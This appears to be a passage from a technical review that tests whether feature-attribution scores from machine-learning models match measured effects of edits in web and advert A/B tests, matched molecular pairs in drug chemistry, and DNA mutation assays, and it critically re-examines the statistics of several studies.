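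Many experiments probably change the words and the pictures together. The text test adds up only the scores of the words, but the outcome change reflects the whole new page. Suppose a marketer replaces "Join" with "Try free" and also changes the picture. If the new words gain as many clicks as the new picture loses, total clicks stay the same, and correct text scores look wrong. Limiting the text test to pairs with identical pictures would avoid this.

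No later study seems to have applied the statistic to new data, although the conference slides by Kong and colleagues propose extending it to health-care costs and to business decisions made by AI agents. *LiDDA* (2025) describes a related check at LinkedIn, on a model that divides the credit for a customer's action among the marketing messages the customer received, such as emails and adverts. To check the credit given to emails, the company randomly split its members into two groups and measured how the emails affected their behaviour. *LiDDA* reports that the model's credit agreed with the measured effect in the three tests chosen for the comparison. Three tests in one channel are few, and the model scores whole messages rather than words or pictures. But random assignment allowed each score to be compared with the measured effect of the message scored, and a website rarely has such a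 measurement for a single phrase.

### Past edits and edits guided by scores

Kong and colleagues measured how well the scores matched the results of edits that marketers had made before the scores were computed. They conclude that edits guided by the scores are highly likely to improve the success rate, but their experiment didn't include any such edits.

If guided edits behave like past ones, a marketer can use the correlation $\rho$ between score changes and outcome changes to estimate the gain from choosing edits by score. Suppose the two follow a joint normal distribution and the marketer picks the edit with the highest score change out of ten. On average, that edit's score change is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so its expected outcome change is $1.54\rho$ standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation of outcome changes is 0.5 percentage points, the expected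 gain per choice is about 0.13 points for a correlation of 0.17 (Grad-CAM's upper limit on text) and about 0.5 points for a correlation of 0.65 (the upper limit for Integrated Gradients). Even a small correlation can be useful on a site with a lot of traffic.

Guided edits may well behave differently, though. Although an A/B test randomly assigns visitors to versions, the edits themselves are not randomly assigned. If marketers who add the word "free" usually also enlarge the button, the measured gain comes from both changes. The model may attribute the whole gain to the word, and the score changes will still track the outcome changes as long as marketers keep making both changes. A marketer who follows the scores and adds only the word will then get a smaller gain than expected. Kong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their introduction, saying that the cause of an experiment's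 result is hard to establish unless someone deliberately designed the treatment relative to the control.

Following the scores also leads to pages unlike those in the training data. A marketer told that "free" has a high score may put it in every line. Past experiments contain few pages like that, so good agreement on past edits provides little evidence about them. Someone who always picks the highest of many scores will also tend to pick cases where the model overestimates by a lot.

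The Amazon team demonstrated its system to tens of professional marketers. The screen overlaid the scores on the page and displayed a "Trust Score" based on the correlation results. The feedback was mostly positive, and one marketer said that the maps made analysing templates faster. This is evidence that marketers like the tool, but the paper reports no data on whether their next experiments did better.

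### Removing what a heatmap highlights

Farseev, Gossoudarev and colleagues (2024), in *SOMONITOR*, used a heatmap to choose edits to adverts and then measured real clicks. SoMonitor is a marketing tool that combines a click-prediction network with large language models. Its heatmaps show the network's attention weights, which are roughly the proportions in which the network mixes information from different parts of the advert. These weights aren't additive scores and have no sign, so a bright area may attract clicks or put people off.

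The trial used only adverts on which the network's confidence was above average. For each one, the team removed an object the heatmap marked as important, computed a new heatmap, and repeated this until it had three modified versions. It then ran the originals and the modified versions on Meta's platform for one day with the same settings. Together they received 65,107 impressions (showings), 2,243 clicks and 1,162 views of the page the advert linked to.

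The main result is the share of cases in which performance fell after a removal.

| Layout | Click-through rate fell | Page views per click fell | Page views fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout 1 | 0.692 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| Layout 2 | 0.250 | 0.751 | 0.751 |
| Layout 3 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.570 |
| Overall | 0.667 | 0.792 | 0.708 |

Farseev and colleagues don't state how many cases these shares cover, but the trial probably comprised 24 comparisons. Apart from small rounding differences, the shares are all multiples of one thirteenth in the first row, one quarter in the second and one seventh in the third, which suggests that the rows cover 13, 4 and 7 cases. Adding the cases across the rows gives 16, 19 and 17 out of 24, which match the overall shares exactly. The layout where the click-through rate fell in a quarter of cases therefore probably had only four comparisons.

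With 24 comparisons, the overall click result is weak. A fair coin gives 16 or more heads in 24 tosses about 8% of the time. The result for page views per click is stronger, since 19 or more heads occur only 0.3% of the time. Both figures are calculated as if the comparisons were independent, but they aren't, because several modified versions share an original.

Removing the button that invites people to click reduced the click-through rate by 22%, removing the main visual element reduced it by 58%, and removing what the team calls the transparent background reduced it by 64%. If each original had three modified versions, the 24 comparisons involved 32 adverts, with about 2,000 impressions and 70 clicks each. A fall from 70 clicks to 55 could easily be chance, so if the 22% comes from a single advert, it is weak evidence that removing the button had an effect. The two larger drops are unlikely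 to be due to chance alone.

The drops may also overlap, because the team removed the objects one after another and the later versions lacked several. If the button went first, the main visual went second, and both drops are relative to the original, the click-through rate would have been 78% of its original level after the first removal and 42% after the second. The second removal by itself would then have reduced the rate by 46%, not 58%.

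The most important omission is a comparison with objects that had low heatmap scores. Removing almost anything from a finished advert may leave it looking bare or broken. If removing a low-scoring object of the same size also reduces clicks in two thirds of cases, the heatmap did not help predict which removals would reduce clicks. A designer could also have guessed without a heatmap that removing an advert's main picture would reduce clicks.

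Random assignment of viewers is also missing. Braun and Schwartz (2024) point out in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* that advertising platforms show different adverts to different mixes of users, even during the platforms' own A/B tests, so the comparison mixes the effect of the advert with that of the platform's targeting. Using the same settings for every version, as Farseev and colleagues did, doesn't prevent this.

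For example, suppose keen users click 5% of adverts and other users click 2%, whichever version they see. If keen users make up 60% of the audience for the original, its click-through rate is 3.8%. If they make up 30% of the audience for the modified version, its rate is 2.9%. The modified version's rate is 24% lower even though the edit had no effect on anyone, and this difference is slightly larger than the drop reported for the button.

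The researchers also had a commercial interest in a good result. Four of the six worked at SoMin.ai, whose research arm helped develop the tool, and the text of the adverts in the trial promoted SoMonitor itself.

### Edits chosen by predicted clicks

Researchers can use a click-prediction model to choose image edits without any feature scores. In *AdSEE*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2023) changed the faces in adverts shown in Tencent's QQ Browser app, using an image generator that can make a face smile more or turn slightly downwards. A genetic algorithm tried many combinations of these changes over 20 generations, each time keeping and recombining those with the highest predicted click rates.

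In the offline test, the predicted click rate rose for every advert. The average rise was 4.9 percentage points, almost half the dataset's average measured rate of 10.3%. The algorithm searched for whatever had the highest predicted rate, so it would have found predicted increases even if the model had been badly wrong about users.

The online test is better evidence. For five days in February 2022, the app showed 250 edited adverts and their 250 originals. The edited adverts had a higher click rate every day, and Jiang and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant. But the app's recommendation system also showed the edited adverts more often, so it may have shown them to different people. The viewers were employees and beta testers who had agreed to take part, so they may not resemble ordinary users.

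This trial tested the model's predicted changes, not an attribution method. Jiang and colleagues did examine single features by letting the algorithm change one aspect of a face at a time. Smiling, looking slightly downwards and having more feminine features raised the predicted click rate most. But the online test used the combined edits, so it can't show whether each change attracts clicks by itself.

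### Edits learned from real clicks

The largest trial is from the Chinese online shop JD.com. In *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) began with something close to feature scores. They used a vision-language model to describe more than 550,000 advert images by 51 attributes, such as font size and background type. They then selected 28 attributes related to the click-through rate, mainly using analysis of variance and a random forest. Analysis of variance tests whether average click rates differ between images with different values of an attribute. A random forest combines many decision trees and measures how much each attribute helps to predict the click rate.

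These importances describe the whole collection of adverts, not what raised or lowered the prediction for one image, so they can't produce a score change for an edit pair. Another language model used them as a list of things worth changing. It compared images of the same product that had different click rates and wrote suggestions for improving the weaker image. The team trained a smaller model on about 100,000 of these examples. The team then put edited images online, recorded the clicks, and trained the model further to prefer the suggestions that had worked.

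The final test ran for one week in 44 product categories, with about 20 million impressions. An image generator made the suggested edits, and people reviewed the results before they went online. The edited adverts had a click-through rate 6.86% higher than that of the originals. This is a relative gain, so a rate of 2.00% would become about 2.14%. Among the categories that Zhang and colleagues list, the gains ranged from 3.28% for personal care to 14.01% for home appliances.

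Comparisons within the trial suggest that the 28 attributes explain little of this gain. A version of the model that used the same attributes and learned from the same clicks, but lacked a refinement that makes it less sensitive to the order of its suggestions, gained only 0.68%. Google's general-purpose model Gemini, which had none of this training, gained 5.52% with its own suggestions, and OpenAI's GPT gained 3.25%.

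Gemini's result is surprising because, when shown two images of the same product, it picked the one with the higher click-through rate in 49% of cases, no better than guessing. The specially trained predictor was right in only 59.6% of cases with the 28 attributes and 58.5% without them. Proposing a clearer layout or a cleaner background is evidently easier than ranking two existing adverts.

A rise in clicks is therefore a weak test of attribution methods. If a marketer follows the scores and clicks go up by 5%, the scores may not have contributed, since a general-purpose model produced a similar increase in JD.com's trial without them. A convincing trial would use the same image generator for every edit and assign viewers at random. It would compare edits to high-scoring parts with edits to low-scoring parts and with edits suggested by a model that had no access to the scores.

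## Do atom scores match measured differences between similar molecules?

When a promising drug compound dissolves poorly or the liver breaks it down too fast, chemists swap one small part of the molecule and measure the new compound. Their databases hold thousands of pairs of molecules that differ by one such edit, and several teams have used these pairs to test atom scores. These teams report correlations and errors, whereas Kong and colleagues published only ratios between methods.

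### Matched pairs and activity cliffs

A matched molecular pair is two compounds that share a core and differ in one fragment attached at the same place. If a laboratory has measured both compounds, they form an edit pair. The model is often a graph neural network, which treats atoms as points joined by bonds and passes information between neighbouring atoms before making a prediction. An attribution method then scores each atom.

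Matched pairs of molecules avoid two problems that arise with web pages. Software can list which atoms changed, so nobody has to choose a similarity threshold, as they would when comparing screenshots. Web page outcomes also depend on who visits that day, a source of variation that solubility measurements don't have.

Some pairs are activity cliffs, in which a small structural change has a large effect. The usual cutoff is a tenfold difference in potency, or one unit on a logarithmic scale. Ji describes a similar case for the efflux ratio, which measures how fast cells pump a compound out relative to how fast it gets in. Swapping one nitrogen-containing ring for another changed the ratio greatly. The first ring anchors the molecule to the pump, which lets a group in the core bind to it too. None of Ji's models predicted the high ratio. A correct score for the core should differ between the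 two molecules, even though the core is the same in both.

The number of cliffs in a dataset depends on how researchers measure similarity. Dabrowski-Tumanski, Topolski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs*, compared several measures on 1,924 compounds tested against a coronavirus enzyme. With the same 90% similarity cutoff, one measure gave 142 cliffs and another gave 7,903. A method's success rate on one set of cliffs may therefore be a poor predictor of its success rate on another.

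### Getting the direction right

In *Benchmarking molecular feature attribution methods with activity cliffs* (2021; journal version 2022), Jiménez-Luna, Skalic and Weskamp used activity cliffs to test atom scores. Earlier quantitative tests had only checked whether a method could find a known substructure. In the new benchmark, scores for older kinds of model tended to do better than scores for neural networks, but no method worked consistently on molecules the model had not seen.

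Amara, Rodríguez-Pérez and Jiménez-Luna (2023) reused the data in *Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks*. Of the original 723 protein targets, they kept the 350 with at least 50 training pairs. The two compounds in a pair share at least half their structure and differ at least tenfold in potency. No compound appears in both the training and test pairs.

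The main measure is global direction, the share of molecule pairs for which the atom scores give the correct sign of the measured difference. The benchmark averages the scores of the differing atoms instead of adding them up, which can reverse the predicted sign. Suppose a chemist replaces a six-atom ring, in which every atom scores 0.1, with a single chlorine atom that scores 0.3. The sum falls from 0.6 to 0.3, but the average rises from 0.1 to 0.3. So a method can fail this benchmark and still pass a test based on sums.

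The best combination was a random forest with atom masking, which replaces each atom with a type absent from the data and records the change in prediction. Amara and colleagues tried to narrow the gap between the neural networks and the random forest by adding a training term that makes a network predict each pair's difference in potency from the differing atoms alone. Global direction improved for 60% to 66% of the targets, depending on the attribution method, but the network's average prediction error rose from 0.34 to 0.47 log units. All the methods did clearly worse when the differing fragments made up less than about 10% to 15% of the molecule.

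*Framework for evaluating explainable AI in antimicrobial drug discovery* treats a difference in the core's scores as a possible explanation for lost activity rather than a fault. Across 298 cliffs among antibiotics, such a difference could explain the loss in 92% of pairs for a random forest and 69% for a graph network. This difference would be correct in the efflux example, but it would be leakage with no chemical basis for a property to which each fragment contributes a fixed amount.

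### Molecules the model has already seen

*When machine learning models learn chemistry I* (Janssen, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) introduces a testing workflow called WISP, built around matched pairs of similar molecules. Its general-purpose scoring method replaces each atom with up to 12 other elements, keeps the replacements that give a valid molecule, and averages the changes in the model's prediction. A typical molecule of 27 atoms needs about 324 extra model runs. Ji uses the name WISP for this scoring method.

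The workflow compares the model's predicted change with both the fragments' score change and the whole molecule's score change. It also compares the whole molecule's score change with the measured change. It doesn't do this for the fragments, although a chemist planning a swap would want to know how their score change compares with the measured change.

For one test property, Crippen logP, the correct atom scores are known, because the formula estimates how strongly a compound prefers fat to water by adding up a fixed contribution for each type of atom. Even when these contributions replaced a model's scores, the squared correlation between the fragments' change and the total change was 0.93 rather than 1. An atom's type depends on its neighbours, so swapping a fragment can change the type of the core atom beside it. For example, a carbonyl group contributes +0.11 next to an aromatic ring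 but −0.15 next to an ordinary carbon chain. Counting the neighbouring core atom as part of the edit brought the squared correlation much closer to 1.

Janssen and colleagues trained a graph network to imitate the formula, and the squared correlation between fragment scores and the predicted change was 0.77 on test molecules. When they compared the scores with the target values themselves, the results depended heavily on whether the model had seen the molecules during training. The last two rows of the table come from the sequel, *When machine learning models learn chemistry II* (Janssen, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026).

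| Property | Squared correlation, training pairs | Squared correlation, test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Crippen logP (calculated) | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Preference for fat over water (measured) | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Solubility in water | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Blocking Factor Xa, a clotting enzyme | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Causing mutations (Ames test) | 0.86 | 0.09 |

The Factor Xa scores match the measurements almost perfectly on molecules from the training set and hardly at all on new ones. Two other attribution methods, one of them based on SHAP, gave much the same result. The agreement on training pairs mostly reflects what the model has memorised. The poor match on new molecules is probably due mostly to the model, because the direction of the whole-molecule scores still matched the model's predictions in 76% to 85% of test pairs. The squared correlation between predictions and measurements for single test molecules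 was a respectable 0.63, but a model can tell families of molecules apart and still misjudge the differences within a family.

The solubility result looks encouraging, but the test set had only 44 pairs. Fragment size also matters. The main tests limited each fragment to 20% of the molecule. Janssen and colleagues report in the first paper's Supporting Information that removing this limit reduced the squared correlation between fragment scores and predictions for Crippen logP from 0.79 to 0.56 on training pairs.

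### MolLedger and its four measures

Ji compares the change in the fragments' scores with the measured change, which WISP does not do. The data cover 14,539 molecules and 11 properties that determine how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug.

MolLedger, Ji's own graph network, calculates a score for each atom and adds the scores to get its prediction. Each score can depend on the rest of the molecule through the global context vector, a short summary of the whole molecule. For comparison, Ji trained a standard graph network and explained it afterwards with Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, WISP and LIME. LIME removes random sets of atoms and fits a linear formula to the resulting predictions, much as Kernel SHAP does.

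Let $s_i$ be the score of atom $i$ and $\hat y$ the prediction. For a matched pair, let $\Delta c$ be the score change of the swapped fragments, $\Delta k$ the change in the core's total score, and $\Delta Y$ the outcome change. The four measures are:

- **Concordance** is the probability that an atom with a relevant chemical property scores higher than an atom without it (or lower, if the property should reduce the outcome). A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. This is a measure of plausibility.
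- **Exactness gap** is $|\hat y - \sum_i s_i|$, the amount by which the scores fail to add up to the prediction. For methods with a baseline, Ji first subtracts the baseline prediction from $\hat y$.
- **Leakage** is the core's share of the total movement in scores:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{|\Delta k|}{|\Delta k| + |\Delta c|}.$$

- **Explained error** is $|\Delta c - \Delta Y|$, the distance between the fragments' score change and the measured change.

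Ji's leakage is a share between 0 and 1, whereas the banner example used a plain difference. In that example, the edited phrase's score changed by 3.5 and the other phrase's by 1.5, so the share is 1.5 / (3.5 + 1.5) = 0.30. Ji counts the core atom next to the fragment as part of the edit, for the reason the Crippen formula illustrates.

MolLedger's exactness gap is always zero, but its scores can still be wrong. Ji proves that a large enough version of the network can produce any set of predictions while dividing each one among the atoms in any positive proportions. Suppose it divides each prediction equally, and a chemist swaps two atoms in a ten-atom molecule, raising the prediction from 3 to 4. Every atom's score rises from 0.3 to 0.4, so the two swapped atoms gain 0.2 in total and the eight core atoms gain 0.8. The leakage is therefore 0.8, even though the scores still add up to the prediction.

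Bhattacharya and Roy (2026), in *An Additive MLP–GNN Framework for Characterizing Chemical and Structural Contributions*, give a similar warning about their own solubility model. The model splits each predicted change exactly into a part from general chemical properties and a part from the molecule's structure, but they say the parts show how the model uses its inputs and are not physical causes.

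### How much error does the attribution add?

Most usefully, Ji compares the explained error with the model's own error on the same pairs, $|\Delta \hat y - \Delta Y|$, where $\Delta \hat y$ is the predicted change. If the model is off by 0.36 on average and the fragments' scores are off by 0.98, the attribution method has added 0.62. Kong and colleagues' correlations can't separate the model's error from the error added by the attribution method.

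The table gives average errors for six of the 11 properties, all on logarithmic scales. Caco-2 permeability measures how easily a compound crosses a layer of intestinal cells.

| Property | MolLedger: predictions | MolLedger: scores | Standard network: predictions | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Grad-CAM | WISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logD (fat solubility) | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 2.85 |
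| Kinetic solubility | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 2.28 | 2.42 | 1.29 | 4.49 |
| Breakdown by mouse liver cells | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 3.03 | 2.65 | 1.63 | 6.13 |
| Caco-2 permeability | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 3.72 | 3.18 | 0.67 | 2.03 |
| Solubility in water | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 4.01 | 3.60 | 1.00 | 2.80 |
| Binding in mouse muscle | 1.95 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 2.61 | 2.67 | 1.47 | 7.77 |

The two networks predict the changes about equally well, so the large errors of the four methods applied afterwards don't come from a worse model. On logD, MolLedger's scores add 0.03 to the model's error, while the four methods add between 0.53 and 2.49. Ji concludes that most of the error in MolLedger's scores comes from the model's predictions. This holds for most properties, but for solubility in water the scores add 0.29 to a prediction error of 0.27.

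In the last row, MolLedger's scores are closer to the muscle measurements than its predictions are, so the attribution seems to add −0.20 of error. This can happen when two errors cancel. If the measured change is 1.0 and the model predicts 1.8, the model is off by 0.8. If the attribution then assigns 0.5 of the predicted change to the core, the fragments' score change is 1.3, which is off by only 0.3. Subtracting average errors therefore gives a minimum for the typical gap between score change and predicted change, and the true gap may be larger. The muscle result is also uncertain because Ji had only 400 training molecules for this property.

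Ji doesn't report the error from predicting no change for every pair. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether Grad-CAM's error of 0.67 on Caco-2 permeability is low enough for its scores to be useful.

### Where the other methods fail

Ji blames the four methods' poor results on high leakage and, for Grad-CAM and WISP, also on scores that don't add up to the correct total. But on all 11 properties, Grad-CAM leaks more than Integrated Gradients and still has a smaller explained error.

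| Leakage | MolLedger | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Grad-CAM | WISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logD | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Kinetic solubility | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Caco-2 permeability | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Solubility in water | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

A baseline that differs between the two molecules explains the puzzle better. For Integrated Gradients, Ji uses a baseline with the same atoms and bonds as the molecule but blank atom features. When a swap changes the number of atoms or how they connect, the two compounds have different baselines, and the network may make very different predictions for them. Apart from the small error of the numerical integration,

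$$\text{predicted change} = \Delta c + \Delta k + \text{change in baseline prediction}.$$

Ji notes that the last term belongs to neither the fragment nor the core and leaves it out of the leakage measure. For solubility in water, Integrated Gradients has the lowest leakage of the five methods in the table, 0.16, but the largest explained error, 4.01. An error of 4 on this scale is a factor of 10,000. With that leakage, the core's scores typically changed by about a fifth as much as the fragments' scores. This is too little to account for most of the error, so the baseline is the likely cause.

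LIME has the same weakness because it fits a new constant term for each molecule and Ji leaves that term out too. Grad-CAM's baseline sets all the network's internal activations to zero. Zeros sum and average to zero for any number of atoms, so this baseline is the same for every molecule and cancels out.

No real molecule has blank atoms, so training does little to constrain the network's prediction for a molecule that does. This would explain why the results for Integrated Gradients vary so much when Ji retrains the network from a different random start. On Caco-2 permeability, the average error over three runs was 3.72 and the standard deviation was 3.05. Two molecules with different numbers of atoms also can't easily share a blank baseline, as two web pages can. A tester can at least report how much the baseline prediction changed.

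WISP's large errors have another cause. Its scores are average effects of swapping single atoms, and they need not add up to the prediction. On logD, their sum differs from the prediction by 3.12 on average. Janssen and colleagues evaluate the same scores by correlation, which ignores scale, and get much better results. Ji reports no correlations for the fragments' score changes, so the methods might rank differently by Kong and colleagues' measure.

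### Why logD is the easy case

MolLedger's leakage is lowest for logD, at 0.16, and highest for Caco-2 permeability, at 0.48. LogD is roughly a sum of fixed amounts for each atom, as in the Crippen formula, with an adjustment for electrical charge, so a new fragment mostly doesn't change the core's contribution. The other properties depend more on combinations of factors. For example, to get into a cell, a compound must cross the membrane and also avoid the pumps that would remove it.

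The methods applied to the standard network lack this advantage. LIME's leakage on logD is 0.50, its second highest on any property. A network can predict a nearly additive property accurately without calculating it additively, so a large leakage doesn't prove that the fragments interact in reality.

Reducing leakage can make predictions worse. Ji also trained MolLedger without the global context vector, so that an atom's score depended only on its surroundings. For kinetic solubility, leakage fell from 0.43 to 0.18, but the prediction error rose from 0.74 to 0.96. The explained error hardly changed, going from 0.96 to 0.98. The context vector improved the predictions through the core's scores, so a chemist who reads only the swapped fragment's scores would gain almost nothing from the improvement.

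### Opposite signs for the same network

For each property in the main comparison, Ji examined the matched pair with the largest measured difference. In the kinetic solubility pair, a nitrile replaces a greasy ring called methylthiophene. The nitrile is a small polar group of two atoms that helps the compound stay dissolved. A chemist would expect negative scores on the ring and positive scores on the nitrile.

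WISP gave the expected signs for the standard network. Integrated Gradients and LIME gave positive scores to both fragments, and Grad-CAM gave negative scores to both. All four methods explained the same network's predictions for the same two molecules. MolLedger also gave the expected signs.

The disagreement doesn't quite prove, as Ji claims, that methods applied after training are unreliable. A score's sign depends on the baseline, and these methods use different ones: blank features, missing atoms, zero activations or other elements. Even when both fragments have positive scores, the score change can be correct if the nitrile's total is higher than the ring's. But a chemist usually sees coloured atoms on one molecule before anyone has made the second. On the Integrated Gradients map, the ring that stops the compound from dissolving would look worth keeping.

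### How fair is the comparison?

Ji designed MolLedger and also chose the tests, some of which suit it. MolLedger's exactness gap is zero by construction. The explained error favours scores on the same scale as the measurements, and MolLedger learns its scores by making their sum match those measurements.

MolLedger's training also includes an extra term that rewards scores for correlating with each atom's Crippen contribution or, for the two Caco-2 properties, with its polar surface area. The term doesn't apply to half-life. Ji measures concordance with other properties, such as whether an atom can donate a hydrogen bond, but these are closely related to the training targets. On Caco-2 permeability, concordance was 0.94 with the extra term and 0.66 without it, so much of MolLedger's plausibility comes from this term.

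High concordance doesn't guarantee a match with measurements. GNAN, an earlier additive network that Ji trained with the same term, had the highest concordance on logD, 0.97, but its explained error was 0.66, compared with 0.38 for MolLedger. Training with the term can also make atom scores wrong. In one pair, liver enzymes attack a flexible chain with a polar end, so the chain speeds up the drug's breakdown. MolLedger correctly gave all the chain's atoms positive scores without the term, but with it gave the oxygen and the amino group negative scores, because polar atoms have negative Crippen contributions.

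Removing the extra term changed the explained error less. It was then 0.42 on logD, 0.98 on kinetic solubility and 0.59 on solubility in water, close to the figures in the table. MolLedger's match with measured changes therefore seems to come mainly from its additive design.

More seriously, only one molecule of each pair had to be in the test set. The other's measured value may have been in the training data, which would make one of the two values being compared easy to predict. Ji kept molecules with the same ring framework together when dividing the data. If a swap replaces a methyl group with chlorine, the framework stays the same, so both molecules are in the test set. If it replaces a ring, the frameworks differ, and the other molecule may be in the training set. In all three pairs that Ji discusses in the main text, the two molecules have different ring frameworks.

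Both networks trained on the same molecules, so this overlap shouldn't affect the ranking of the methods much. It probably makes all the errors smaller than they would be for entirely new compounds. The Factor Xa results show how large the difference in error between familiar and new molecules can be.

*Structure-Aware Compound–Protein Affinity Prediction via Graph Neural Networks with Group Lasso Regularization* has the same weakness, because it assigns each pair to the training or test set based only on the pair's first compound. Its pairs can also overlap heavily. For one enzyme, 216 compounds produced 11,210 activity-cliff pairs, so each compound appears in about 100 pairs on average, and one bad measurement can distort every pair that includes that compound.

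## Do scores on DNA letters match the measured effects of mutations?

A laboratory can make every possible one-letter edit to a short stretch of DNA and measure all their effects in one experiment. Chemists, by contrast, can check atom scores only on molecules that somebody has chosen to make.

### Measuring every one-letter edit

DNA is a long string made up of four letters, A, C, G and T. Some stretches, called promoters and enhancers, control how active a gene is. They contain sites where proteins called transcription factors bind and raise or lower the gene's activity. A cell uses a gene by first copying it into RNA, so the gene's activity can be measured by counting the RNA copies.

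A massively parallel reporter assay measures thousands of such stretches at once. Movva, Greenside and colleagues (2019), in *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models*, describe the usual steps:

1. Researchers make the stretches, typically 100 to 200 letters long, and insert each one into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, next to a reporter gene.
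2. They give each reporter gene a barcode, a short sequence that identifies the stretch beside it.
3. They put the plasmids into living cells, which copy the reporter genes into RNA. A more active stretch produces more copies.
4. They sequence the RNA and count the barcodes.

Activity is the RNA count for each barcode divided by the number of plasmids with that barcode. If the original stretch yields 200 RNA copies per 100 plasmids and a mutant yields 50 from the same number of plasmids, the mutant is a quarter as active. On the base-2 logarithmic scale common in this field, the outcome change is −2.

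Saturation mutagenesis applies such an assay to every one-letter mutant of a sequence. Each position has three alternative letters, so a 300-letter enhancer has 900 mutants. Each mutant forms an edit pair with the original. Many teams use a public dataset from CAGI5, a contest in predicting the effects of mutations. *Meta‐analysis of massively parallel reporter assays enables prediction of regulatory function* reports that the dataset covers 17,500 mutations in 14 regions and that contestants received a quarter of the results for training. Later studies report 15 regions.

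These edit pairs have two advantages over those from web pages: exactly one feature changes, and harmful edits stay in the data. But the assay measures a short stretch of DNA on a plasmid, not in its chromosome. It also covers only single edits, because the same 300-letter enhancer has more than 400,000 double mutants.

### Testing the model or testing the scores

In silico mutagenesis, one of the five methods in the audit of genomic models, reruns the model on each mutant. For a change of letter $i$ to $b$, the score is

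$$s_i(b) = f(x \text{ with letter } i \text{ changed to } b) - f(x).$$

Each score is the change the model predicts when a mutation replaces one DNA letter with another. The method resembles feature ablation, but it substitutes a real letter instead of a blank. Because the score is the model's response by definition, comparing it with saturation mutagenesis results tests only the model. If the two disagree, the model or the measurement is wrong.

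Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT score the letters of the original sequence without running mutated sequences through the model. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the original sequence with its activity on a reference sequence, then passes the differences back to the input letters. Comparing these scores with mutation effects measured in the laboratory tests the model and the attribution method together, so a mismatch can come from either.

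A single score for the letter already present also can't show how the effects of its three possible replacements differ. Movva and colleagues examined a mutation that corrects a mismatch in a binding site for the protein JunD, which probably lets JunD bind and raise the gene's activity. Changing the same letter to either of the other two might do nothing. In silico mutagenesis loses this information too when researchers keep only the largest effect at each position, as many do, and the scores then no longer equal the predicted change for every mutation.

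### How well do models predict mutations?

Movva and colleagues built MPRA-DragoNN, an early neural network for reporter assays. They trained it on about 457,000 DNA sequences, each 145 letters long, and tested it on a chromosome left out of training. The rank correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.28 in the best of four experimental conditions and between 0.14 and 0.22 in the others. The measurements were noisy, with an average rank correlation of only 0.40 between repeat runs. The noise ceiling, the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach, is above 0.40.

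Those figures compare different stretches of DNA. To test mutations, the team used an independent assay with much better agreement between repeats (0.85). Of about 8,000 measured effects, 40 were statistically significant, and in silico mutagenesis predicted the right direction for 32 of them. Random guessing would get at least 32 right about once in 11,000 attempts. But these 40 mutations had the clearest effects, so the model may do much worse on the rest.

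Results also vary from one enhancer to the next. *Single-cell spatial multi-omics and deep learning dissect enhancer-driven gene regulatory networks* (Bravo González-Blas, Matetovici and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeepLiver, a model of gene control in the liver, and compared its in silico mutagenesis with saturation mutagenesis of six enhancers. The correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.75, so a test on only one of these enhancers could have made the model look poor or good.

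Training can change how well scores match measured effects, even when the scoring method stays the same. In *EvoAug*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on artificially altered DNA, such as sequences with random insertions and deletions, while keeping the original labels. After further training on unaltered DNA, these networks predicted the effects of the CAGI5 mutations better than networks with ordinary training. Without that second stage, networks trained on random one-letter mutations did badly, because they had learned from thousands of examples that such mutations make no difference.

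The strongest recent results come from AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that takes a million letters of DNA as input. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57 on the CAGI5 set, about the same as two other recent models. This figure uses the model's prediction of how open the DNA is to proteins in the matching cell type. A regression that combined predictions for all cell types reached 0.63, and adding other kinds of prediction raised this to 0.65. Unlike the first method, the regression has to learn its weights from measured mutations.

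Part of the remaining gap may arise because openness and activity are different outcomes, so a model that predicts openness perfectly could still fail to match reporter assay results. Bravo González-Blas and colleagues ran reporter assays on DNA regions that are open in mouse liver cells, and only 40.5% of those with reliable measurements were active. Of the 2,913 active regions, 806 were active only in living mouse livers and 921 only in a human liver-cancer cell line.

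AlphaGenome's results also show that a correlation can depend heavily on predicting the direction of effects. Avsec and colleagues compared the model's predictions with 17,675 estimated effects of natural variants on gene activity. These estimates come from comparing people and then using statistical analysis to find the variant most likely to be responsible for the differences. The rank correlation was 0.50, but it fell to 0.10 when the team ignored the signs and compared only the sizes. The model was fairly good at distinguishing increases from decreases but poor at ranking the effects by size.

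### DeepLIFT against the laboratory

Movva and colleagues compared DeepLIFT scores with letter scores that other researchers had derived from the reporter assay. The assay covered each region with overlapping stretches, each starting five letters after the previous one. Neighbouring stretches share 140 letters and differ by five at each end, so they form an edit pair. The statistical method Sharpr uses many such overlaps to estimate each letter's contribution to activity.

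Across about 328,000 places that matched a known binding pattern, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.43. When the team averaged the scores over all the places that matched the same pattern, the correlation rose to 0.86. Averaging removes much of the noise, but the higher figure only shows that DeepLIFT can identify which kinds of binding site usually raise activity. The 0.43 correlation is the relevant one for a researcher who wants to know what one particular site does.

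Neither correlation is independent evidence, because MPRA-DragoNN was trained on the same measurements. The laboratory scores also marked binding sites for the ETS family of proteins less precisely than DeepLIFT did. DeepLIFT highlighted the six central letters, while the Sharpr scores were raised across about 200 letters. This imprecision may explain some of the disagreement at individual sites.

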